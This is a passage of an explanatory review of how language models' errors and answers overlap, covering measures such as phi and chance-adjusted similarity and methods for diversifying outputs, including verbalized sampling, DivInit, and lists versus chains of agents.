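Ignoring the correlation can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Some statistical methods estimate a model's error rates from the consistency of its repeated answers, without reference labels. If such a method assumes that the answers are independent, it treats ten identical answers as strong evidence that the answer is right, although the model may be repeating the same mistake. A method of this kind underestimated the total error in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set that Zhang and Martinez tested.

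### Whether two models make the same mistake

The phi coefficient uses only whether each model was wrong, so it treats two models that give different wrong answers the same as two that give the same wrong answer. This doesn't matter on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. With four options, whether models share a wrong answer can change the result of a vote, because the correct answer may still get the most votes if the wrong votes are split.

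*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Excluding questions that either model gets right prevents two accurate models from appearing similar just because both are often right. If models chose among the wrong options at random, their answers would match a third of the time on four-option questions. The paper puts this chance rate at 12.7% for a set with 3 to 10 options per question, mostly 10.

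The random baseline of one third is probably too low for many tests, because writers of multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong option. If 60% of a model's errors fall on one wrong option and 20% on each of the other two, two models that choose independently with these probabilities will match 44% of the time. A match rate above one third can therefore reflect how the questions are written as well as similarity between the models. Either way, both models will tend to vote for the tempting option, which makes a wrong majority more likely.

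The match rate also doesn't measure how often the two models are wrong on the same question. If each model is usually right when the other is wrong, but they give the same wrong answer on the few questions they both miss, their match rate is still 100%.

Ratings on a scale aren't simply right or wrong, so Kim and colleagues measure error as the difference between a model's rating and a human rating. They had models rate from 1 to 10 how well a résumé fits a job, then calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that the two models tend to overrate and underrate the same applicants.

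### Chance-adjusted similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine joint errors and matching answers in one measure, which they call CAPA. It starts from the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have, and divides by the largest excess possible:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

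The measure calculates observed agreement from the probability that each model assigns to every answer option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that the models agree. The average of this chance over all questions is c_obs.

The expected agreement, c_exp, imagines two independent models. Each gives the correct option the average probability that the real model gives it, written p̄_1 or p̄_2, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options:

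c_exp = p̄_1 p̄_2 + (1 − p̄_1)(1 − p̄_2) × average of 1/(m − 1)

where m is the number of options in a question. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive value means that they agree more. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can assign probability 1 to the option it chose.

The measure extends error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. Like phi, it therefore ignores whether two models that are both wrong gave the same answer, and it equals phi when the two models have the same accuracy.

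The following pairs show how the measures differ. Each model in a pair gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong and puts all its probability on one option for each question.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer | Phi | Match rate when both err | Chance-adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.08 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.28 |
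| 20 | 5 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.57 |

Phi is the same for the two pairs with 12 joint errors, and the match rate is the same for the pairs with three and five matching errors. The chance-adjusted measure has a different value for each of the four pairs, but a single value does not show whether the models err on the same questions or choose the same wrong answers. Explaining why a vote fails therefore requires phi and the match rate as well.

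Comparing models' probabilities rather than just their top answers matters most when models are unsure. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. A model that gives the options 99% and 1% has the same top answer as one that gives them 51% and 49%, but is much more confident.

A model's similarity to itself is therefore usually below 1. For yes/no questions, it equals the error correlation between the model's own repeated samples. The model in the earlier example, which errs on either 5% or 80% of attempts, has a similarity to itself of 0.56. This makes the measure suitable for predicting whether two sampled answers will share an error, but a low value does not prove that two models work differently.

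### What can distort these measures

All these measures depend on the questions in the test. If two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and four of those are questions both get wrong, phi is 0. Adding 100 easy questions that both get right raises phi to 0.11, although neither model has changed. The variation in difficulty creates the correlation, as it did for repeated samples from one model.

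Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher who plans to have models vote on similar questions should leave the effect in, because the vote fails on hard questions regardless of why they are hard. But finding out whether models share particular blind spots requires separating these from difficulty that any solver would face.

Kohli attempts this separation with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli uses their disagreement as a sign of difficulty. Kohli groups questions with similar levels of disagreement and shuffles each model's error record within each group. This keeps each model's error rate in every group but breaks any other link between the models. Shuffling reduced the mean phi from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty in this sense explained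 little of the correlation. However, questions that people find equally clear can still differ in how hard they are for language models, and the method would wrongly count any correlation this causes as a link between particular models.

Faulty reference labels can create a correlation where none exists. If two models never make a mistake but 10% of the labels are wrong, both will appear to err on exactly those questions, and phi will be 1. If two models instead err independently on 10% of yes/no questions each, and 5% of the labels are wrong, each model will appear to err on 14% of questions and both will appear to err on 5%, which gives a phi of 0.25. A researcher would then conclude that any number of such models is worth at most about four independent votes, even though the models' true errors are independent.

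The problem is greatest for accurate models, because label faults make up a larger share of their recorded errors. It also affects questions without a clear answer. Kohli used the most common of the 100 human labels as the reference. All nine models got 51 questions "wrong", but on 22 of these, fewer than half of the people had chosen the reference label. Restricting the test to questions on which at least 80% of the people agreed raised the effective number of votes only from 2.18 to 2.67, so unclear labels cannot explain most of the correlation.

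Independence is also harder to measure when errors are rare. Kohli's estimate became stable with 200 to 300 questions, but the models tested were wrong on about a third of them. If two independent models each had an error rate of 5%, they would both be wrong on fewer than one of 300 questions on average. With so few joint errors, one more can change phi considerably.

### Effective votes do not determine accuracy

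The Kish formula describes the variance of an average, but a majority vote depends on whether more than half of the voters are right on each question. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and the same correlation between samples, and still gain very different amounts from voting.

Two models can have the same error rate and the same correlation between errors but gain different amounts from majority voting. For example, one model might never err on half of a set of yes/no questions and err 40% of the time on the other half, while another errs 10% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. Both have an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.25 between samples, so unlimited samples from either model are equivalent to four independent votes. But the first model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so voting over unlimited samples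 raises its accuracy to 100%. The second is more likely to be wrong on a fifth of the questions, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

To estimate how much accuracy a panel loses to correlated errors, Kohli records how often each model gives each label for each correct label, such as "contradiction". Kohli does this separately for three groups of questions, divided by how much people disagreed on them. A program then simulates votes in which each model draws its label independently according to its own frequencies, and takes the majority. The estimated loss is the simulated accuracy minus the panel's real accuracy.

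This simulation predicted an accuracy of about 94% for the nine models, but their actual accuracy was 72%. It accounts for differences in difficulty between the three groups but not within them, so some of the 22-point gap may still come from questions that are hard for every model. Using ten groups instead of three raised the share of the gap explained by difficulty from 6.8% to 13.5%.

Kohli also suggests that halving the mean phi from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the panel's effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the accuracy gap. The Kish formula supports the increase in effective votes, but the accuracy gain would depend on which questions the models stopped getting wrong together.

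## Why do separate runs give similar answers, and what reduces the overlap?

Agents in separate runs often give the same answer even though they cannot copy from each other. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 language models to pick any word, and 41% of the answers were "serendipity". The study gave every model 31 prompts of this kind, such as a request to name a tree, four times each. It counted only exact matches, so the result does not depend on an embedding model or a judge.

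### How similar the answers are

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Jiang and colleagues compared embeddings. They selected 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a product description or a motto about wealth and success. More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1, and the main results cover 25 of those models. The average similarity between pairs of answers from the same model to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations.

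Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical nine-word motto. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

The team also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct style and ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The models therefore overlap considerably but are not interchangeable.

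Newer models show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about twelve topics, and answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. However, they also found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. Answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar format, and only the last 0.1 or so could reflect repeated ideas. That last 0.1 still matters, because the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

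Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the models in the original study, and 90.2% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But time is one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34.

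Neither study has a human comparison, so it is harder to say whether people would give more varied answers than these. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have also compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that often does so may be reproducing what people write.

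Emily Wenger of Duke University and Yoed Kenett of the Technion gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and more than 100 people, according to Duke's *AI vs Human Creativity*. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better on most tasks. But on every task, the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's, which is consistent with NoveltyBench's smaller comparison with people.

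### Shared training text

Wenger expected this result because commercial models are all trained on much the same text, roughly the whole internet. If the writers of that text compare time to a river far more often than to a glacier, every model trained to predict it will do the same.

This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text generated by other companies' models, but say they cannot check this because the training details are proprietary. Testing the explanation properly would require training otherwise identical models on different collections of text and comparing their answers.

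### Preference training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers that people like. In a common method, people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more probable. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that this kind of training often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses. Researchers call this mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for the most probable value.

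Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore reward a typical answer even if it is no better than an unusual one. The paper expresses this as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

where r is the rating of answer y to prompt x, and r_true is how useful the answer really is. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the weight that raters put on typicality.

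To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

The paper then works out what such ratings do to a model. Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

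π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters favour typical answers, α is positive and γ is greater than 1, so among equally useful answers, the common ones become more common. For example, suppose a base model gives three equally good metaphors probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 3, these become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. A temperature of one third would have the same effect if it applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

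Under the same formula, shared text and preference training could also combine to make different models agree. If two base models both give the first metaphor a probability of 60%, both choose it in 36% of independent attempts. After sharpening with γ = 3, this rises to 78%. Agreement can increase this way without either company copying from the other, as long as both base models start with the same most likely metaphor.

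The evidence for typicality bias is weaker than the evidence that ratings and typicality are correlated. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case the estimate of α would include some real differences in quality. The estimate is also based on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so it cannot be used to calculate γ for a real model.

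Training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that preference training can do so, but reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate. In its experiments, training on example answers could raise or lower a model's diversity towards the level in that data, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Raising the temperature

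If preference training acts like a low temperature, raising the temperature could offset its pull toward typical answers, but useful answers would also lose some of their advantage over useless ones. Suppose a program could apply a temperature of γ to whole answers. The exponent on π_ref would return to 1, which would remove the extra advantage of typical answers. It would also divide r_true, the term that favors useful answers, by α + β instead of β.

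Real programs apply the temperature to each token, which causes a further problem. Suppose a model is choosing a metaphor, and "river" has a probability of 95% and "thief" has 5%. At a temperature of 2, "thief" rises only to 19%. Elsewhere in the sentence, one sensible word might have 99%, with the last 1% divided equally among 100 unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability rises to 50%. The text can therefore become incoherent well before the ideas become equally likely.

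Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, set to exclude tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Raising the temperature uses no extra tokens, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the answers got worse in this experiment.

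Schaeffer and colleagues object that the result is weak evidence about other remedies, because min-p may not increase diversity. They found no advantage for min-p in quality, diversity or the balance between them in the human ratings that its inventors collected. They also criticise Jiang and colleagues for concluding that the solution must come from training. Another version of the Jiang paper, however, describes training as one component alongside methods that leave the model unchanged.

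### Rewording the prompt

Asking for something unusual takes almost as little effort as changing the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on all 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

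All five rewordings increased the spread of the embeddings. The poet prompt raised effective rank the most. Effective rank here is a measure related to the Vendi score, calculated from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance. The average rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for answers from a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers from all models.

The effective number of ideas rose only slightly, from 3.34 with the original prompt to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the labelling model could not classify 39% to 45% of the reworded answers, compared with 20% of the originals, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted. The study did not assess quality, and its gains in effective rank are a poor measure of how many more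 ideas a user would get.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a larger change to the prompt. In the paper's example, five ordinary requests for one joke about coffee all return the same joke, about coffee getting mugged. With verbalized sampling, a single request asks for five jokes and the probability of each. A program can collect 50 jokes by sending this request ten times. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a chosen limit, which pushes the model towards less typical ones.

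The method relies on the idea that each kind of prompt has its own most probable response. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke. If the prompt instead asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most probable response is a list that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text. The model can then return several different jokes while staying close to its most probable response.

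*Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests in creative writing, and human evaluation scores 25.7% higher. The answers recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more. The paper reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Getting five answers per call reduces the number of calls, although each output is longer. The paper also reports that quality declines if a call asks for too many answers, so one very long list is not a good substitute for repeated calls.

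Verbalized sampling asks a model to list several answers with their probabilities, but the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all the answers in one list. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, verbalized sampling covered 89.8% of the possible answers using Llama 8B, compared with 88.6% for the plain request. With GPT-4o, the figures were 84.3% and 89.8%. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling performs similarly to the plain list, if not worse.

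Other researchers have found that verbalized sampling can reduce quality. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that without an instruction about length, models wrote single-sentence snippets instead of full stories. A test that measures only variety could miss this failure. The paper therefore follows the original method and sets a target of 400 words.

*Creative Priming* (2026) collected 64 answers per prompt, in eight calls that each returned eight of the model's less probable answers. Compared with direct requests, this method lowered the judge score from 90.6 to 83.2 with GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 with GPT-5.4. The original paper instead reported higher human ratings, but it used different models and prompts. Asking for improbable answers may also have lowered the scores, since an answer can be improbable simply because it is bad.

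### Mapping directions before generating

Another approach is to make a plan first, then assign each run a different part of it. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested this on twelve tasks. The models wrote eight-sentence stories, slogans of up to six words, and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key.

The process begins with one planning call at temperature 0 to get five broad directions for the answers. The directions must differ in content, not just in tone or wording, and each must leave room for many answers. A program checks that there are exactly five and divides the work equally among them. For 150 answers, each direction gets 30 separate calls at temperature 1. Each call includes the task and its own direction, but none of the other answers. The strongest version also includes an instruction to make the answer stand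 out from other possible answers to the same task.

The table shows how much this version increased the mean pairwise distance between answers, compared with 150 ordinary runs. It also includes the instruction to stand out, used alone, and the best method in which agents saw other agents' earlier answers before writing their own. The costs are for GPT-5.4 and cover all tokens, including those in the planning call and any discarded first drafts.

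| Method | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | about 1.1 times |
| Five directions and the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.61 times |
| Seeing other agents' earlier answers | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.71 times |

Planning first therefore gave about as much spread as showing agents each other's work, or more, while using less than half the tokens. Much of the 61% increase in tokens probably comes from repeating the assigned direction in all 150 prompts, because the planning call is short.

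Ibrahim and colleagues also clustered the embeddings of all the answers to each prompt into 12 or 15 regions, because mean distance cannot show whether the answers cover more kinds of idea. They then measured how evenly random subsets of the answers were spread across the regions. Matching the spread of all 150 ordinary answers took an average of 7.4 answers from the directed runs and 17.9 from the runs given only the instruction to stand out.

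However, methods that showed agents earlier answers produced a greater distance between each answer and its nearest neighbour than the directed method did. Dividing the work into five directions separates the groups, but the 30 answers within a group can still repeat one another.

The researchers tested for loss of quality, but only with automatic scores. These rose when they added the instruction to stand out, and combining that instruction with directions also scored well. For slogans, however, the main score was higher when a slogan used phrases that the others did not, so it was nearly another measure of diversity. When the researchers replaced that score with ratings from GPT-5.4, or left the slogans out, the combination still improved quality, but directions alone no longer had a reliable benefit. No people rated the answers, so a user cannot yet assume that the additional ideas are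 worth reading.

### Why similar first searches fail together

Overlap causes a different problem when agents search for information. A search agent writes a query, reads the documents it finds, and decides whether to search again or answer. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) studied groups of four search agents that worked separately on the same question.

Agents that begin with nearly the same query will find nearly the same documents. Each agent chooses its next query after reading those documents, so a misleading result can send all four in the same wrong direction. For one test question, the agents had to find which NASA award had funded a particular researcher's contribution to a paper identified only through a news article. Each of the four agents put the date, the journalist, the website and the researcher into one long query. They all found the same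 wrong award number in a different paper and gave it as their answer.

A simplified example shows how much sharing search results can matter. Suppose an agent's first query has a 50% chance of finding useful documents. If it finds them, the agent answers correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise it always fails, so a single agent is right 40% of the time. If four agents make independent first searches, there is an 87% chance that at least one is right. If all four receive the same documents, that chance falls to about 50%, because half the time none of them has useful documents.

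Murali and colleagues measured the difference between two queries as the share of their distinct words that appear in only one of them. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the questions that all four agents failed were concentrated among those where the agents' first queries were similar and their documents overlapped. This does not prove that similar queries cause failure, since a difficult question might have only one obvious thing to search for. Changing the first query is a better test.

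### Choosing different first queries

Their method, DivInit, changes only the first step. One call asks the model for 16 queries that approach the question from different angles. A program selects the two queries that are furthest apart, and then repeatedly adds the query c that maximises

min d(c, s), over every query s already selected

where d is the difference between two queries. It stops at four, and each agent starts with one of them. From then on, the agents work separately in the usual way, for up to eight steps in total. On the NASA question, three of the four agents now found the right award.

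The researchers tested the method on five sets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. In the table, a question counts as covered if at least one of the four agents answers it correctly. The single-answer columns show accuracy, averaged here over the five sets, after another system combined the four attempts into one answer.

| Model | Coverage, ordinary runs | Coverage, DivInit | Single answer, ordinary runs | Single answer, DivInit |
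|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0% | 27.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 46.0% | 30.8% | 34.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0% | 34.0% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 50.2% | 35.4% | 40.3% |

The paper summarises the gain as five to seven points, which fits every model except the smallest. Murali and colleagues suggest that a very weak model cannot make good use of a varied starting point. Three of the models were also tested on other sets of questions using live web search, and their coverage improved by about three to five points.

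DivInit needs slightly fewer calls than ordinary runs. Four agents with eight steps each normally make 32 calls, but DivInit replaces the four first steps with one shared call, which leaves 29. That call produces a longer output, so the comparison also holds the total token budget fixed. The test for quality is more direct than it was for stories or slogans because the questions have known answers. Single-answer accuracy generally rose along with coverage, but Gemma3-4B did slightly worse by both measures on one of the five sets.

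With Qwen3-8B, ordinary runs tended to improve as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, but their coverage levelled off below what DivInit reached at a temperature of 1. Random variation mostly changes the wording of a query, while asking for different angles makes the model divide up the question.

Applying the selection to later steps brought no further gain on the live web. Agents that start with different documents apparently continue to differ without further selection. Questions with more varied first queries also had more varied queries over the whole search, with a correlation of 0.42 in ordinary runs and 0.35 with DivInit. These figures overstate how long the effect lasts, because the measure for the whole search includes the first query.

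How the program chooses from the 16 queries also matters. On GAIA with Qwen3-8B, choosing the most widely separated queries gave a coverage of 34.0%, while choosing four at random from the same list gave 27.2%. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since GAIA has only 103 questions and the first method scored 30.2% in the main results. Ordinary runs scored 26.0%, so asking for a list of different queries seems to help little unless the program also picks the ones that differ most.

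## When does seeing earlier answers increase diversity?

DivInit starts by having the model write a list of queries, so it can make each one different from those before it. In experiments, lists and chains of agents have produced more diverse answers than separate runs, provided the prompt asks for something new rather than a better version of an earlier answer.

### Why separate draws repeat themselves

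Suppose a model asked for an unusual use for a brick answers "doorstop" 60% of the time, "paperweight" 20%, "bookend" 10%, and "step" and "plant stand" 5% each. The probability that two separate runs give the same answer is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.05², or 41.5%. Four separate runs produce only 2.3 different uses on average.

Now suppose each draw excludes the earlier ones. If the first answer is "doorstop", the other four uses share the whole probability, so "paperweight" rises to 50%, "bookend" to 25% and the last two to 12.5% each. Four draws then always give four different uses, and rare uses appear much more often. A list of four includes "plant stand" about 60% of the time, compared with 18.5% for four separate runs.

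Ruling out earlier answers reduces overlap even between agents that cannot see each other. If two agents each write a list of two uses, their first answers match 41.5% of the time but their second answers match only 25%, because most agents have already listed the most common use.

A real model may not fully follow an instruction to exclude earlier answers, and it can repeat an idea in new words. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Kang and Zhang (2025) tested the effect on place names, which are easy to compare. They told DeepSeek-V3.1 that an alien spaceship had dropped treasures across China and asked which districts or counties the treasures might have landed in. The temperature was 1, and every condition produced 500 locations in total.

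| Locations per call | Number of calls | Distinct locations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 |

Fifty identical lists of ten would have contained only ten distinct locations, so most of the 80 came from differences between the lists. This fits the brick example, in which later items on a list come from a flatter distribution than the first. When the model gave one location at a time, the number of distinct locations stopped rising well before the 500th answer, but it was still rising when the model gave lists. Even in the best condition, 420 of the 500 locations were repeats, because the model wrote each list without seeing the others.

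Kang and Zhang mainly study training with reinforcement learning, in which a program samples several answers, rewards the correct ones and adjusts the model to make them more probable. They chose 20 locations as the correct answers and trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find them. When each training step used 16 separate samples, the model found one correct location, received rewards for it and soon produced nothing else. When it was trained to list 16 locations at a time, its outputs eventually included 77% of the correct locations. Switching from separate samples to lists partway through training also restored some variety.

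### Does visibility still help when agents have different perspectives?

The agents in the treasure experiment all had the same task and no assigned roles. Designers of multi-agent systems often give each agent a different role or perspective, which might prevent repetition even if the agents don't share answers. The experiment by Cui and colleagues tests this by using the same set of perspectives in its parallel runs, chains and lists.

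GPT-5 wrote the 300 open-ended questions, 60 of each of five types. Three types asked for new uses for an object, ways to improve an object, or a connection between two unrelated things, such as a violin and the wind. The other two asked about the consequences of impossible or imaginary events. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B. Each model named 2, 4, 8 or 16 perspectives for each question and wrote a one-sentence answer from each perspective in each of the four rounds.

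The prompts in the paper's appendix include the same instruction for every arrangement, which is to introduce new ideas "while avoiding redundancy with PREVIOUS ANSWERS". In the first round, only the chain's prompts contained previous answers, although a model writing a list could also take its earlier items into account.

The experiment also included mixed arrangements, in which several agents each wrote a short list. The table shows the average Vendi scores for 16 answers in the first round, using one of the three embedding models. It also shows in how many of the 120 pairs of answers the agent could see the earlier answer when writing the later one.

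| Arrangement | Pairs with the earlier answer in view | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of 16 | 120 | 6.67 | 6.40 | 7.66 |
| 2 agents, 8 answers each | 56 | 6.39 | 6.15 | 7.56 |
| 4 agents, 4 answers each | 24 | 6.01 | 5.82 | 7.05 |
| 8 agents, 2 answers each | 8 | 5.35 | 5.19 | 6.38 |
| 16 parallel agents | 0 | 4.20 | 4.17 | 5.24 |
| Chain of 16 | 120 | 4.75 | 5.51 | 6.38 |

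A single list scored 46% to 59% higher than parallel agents, depending on the model. With two perspectives, it scored only 4% to 8% higher, partly because two answers can score at most 2 and partly because two agents have little opportunity to repeat each other.

The ranking hardly changes across settings, even though the measure depends heavily on them. The list scored higher than the parallel runs in all 144 comparisons, which span all the models, numbers of perspectives, rounds and embedding models. It scored higher than the chain in all but two, both in the first round with Gemini and two perspectives. The chain scored higher than the parallel runs in 140 comparisons and trailed by less than half a percent in the other four.

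Cui and colleagues read the answers and found that parallel agents often produced overlapping ideas in the same round, despite their different perspectives. For the question about reading minds, for example, an agent writing about ethics and one writing about politics could both predict the loss of privacy.

### How far visibility explains the gap

Cui and colleagues attribute the low scores of parallel runs to what they call information visibility, meaning that an agent cannot avoid repeating an answer it cannot see. They support this explanation with two further results.

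The parallel runs improved in the second round, when their prompts included the first round's answers. With 16 perspectives, their score rose from 4.20 to 5.10 with GPT-4.1 mini, from 4.17 to 5.05 with Gemini and from 5.24 to 6.05 with Qwen. After that, the scores hardly changed.

This fits the explanation, but parallel agents still could not see each other's answers in the second round; they only had a new, shared set of answers to avoid. In the brick example, telling two agents to avoid "doorstop" lowers the chance that they match from 41.5% to about 34%, because the remaining answers are more evenly balanced. Lists also improved, by 0.61 to 0.87 points, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for the parallel runs. This suggests that ruling out obvious answers helps in general, and not only when agents have worked without seeing each other's answers.

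The scores also appear to cover each round separately, since with two perspectives they stay below 2 throughout. If so, they don't measure whether an answer repeats one from an earlier round, and a user who keeps the answers from all four rounds would need to check for repeats.

With the total fixed at 16 answers, the score generally fell as more agents shared the work. With GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 6.67 for one agent to 4.20 for sixteen. With Qwen, however, two lists of eight sometimes scored slightly higher than one list of sixteen.

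However, diversity falls proportionally much less than the number of earlier answers agents can see. With all three models, having eight agents write two answers each closed almost half the diversity gap between parallel runs and a single list, although the earlier answer was visible in only 8 of the 120 pairs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the score rose from 4.20 with parallel runs to 5.35. If every pair in a set were equally similar, that rise would correspond to a drop in similarity from about 0.68 to 0.60. Making the eight visible pairs completely unrelated would lower the average similarity by only about 0.05, so answers by different agents must also have become less alike.

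The brick example suggests how this can happen. An agent's second answer tends to move away from the answer the model gives most often, so it also overlaps less with answers the agent has not seen. A few short lists may therefore be nearly as good as one long one. Two lists of eight scored only 1% to 4% lower than a single list.

### Why lists did better than chains

Both the list and the chain give every answer access to all the earlier ones, so visibility cannot explain why the list scored higher. The mixed arrangements make the difference more puzzling. With GPT-4.1 mini, eight agents writing two answers each scored 5.35 without seeing each other's answers, while a chain of sixteen scored 4.75 with every earlier answer visible. With the other two models, the eight agents also outscored the chain from the second round onwards.

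Cui and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, a list is one continuous output, while a chain puts earlier answers into a new prompt, so the model may make less use of them. Second, people who write lists usually try to make each item add something, and a model trained on such lists may have learned to vary its answers more when it writes one. The paper says the second reason is a hypothesis, not a causal claim, and its limitations section says the mechanism is still unknown.

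The design does not rule out other explanations. The list prompt contained all 16 perspectives, so the model could save an idea for the perspective that suited it best. Each agent in the chain saw the earlier answers but only its own perspective, so it could not do this. Putting all 16 perspectives in every chain prompt would test whether this difference affected the results.

The wording of the prompt might also have mattered. It asked for new ideas but also told agents to "draw inspiration from" the previous answers, which could have made their answers more like the earlier ones. In the first round, this could have affected only the chains. But the list kept its lead in later rounds, when every prompt contained earlier answers, so this instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

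Lists do not beat chains on every task. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three arrangements on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, using five Qwen3 models. Each problem has one right answer but can have several ways to reach it. A language model reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and the researchers measured diversity as the share of distinct steps in each set of solutions.

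| Model | Distinct steps, parallel | Distinct steps, list | Distinct steps, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 56.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.7% | 61.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.7% | 64.5% | 62.0% |

The chain and the list, which both made earlier solutions visible, produced more varied steps than parallel runs with every model. The chain's steps were more varied than the list's with three of the five models. The parallel and chain conditions aimed for five solutions per problem, while the list prompt left the number open and yielded 2.3 to 3.9 usable ones on average. A smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step, so the measure favours the list and probably overstates its diversity somewhat.

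Results from several tasks and model families support the claim that seeing earlier answers increases diversity, but the evidence that lists do better than chains comes mainly from one experiment with short, open-ended answers.

### What each arrangement costs

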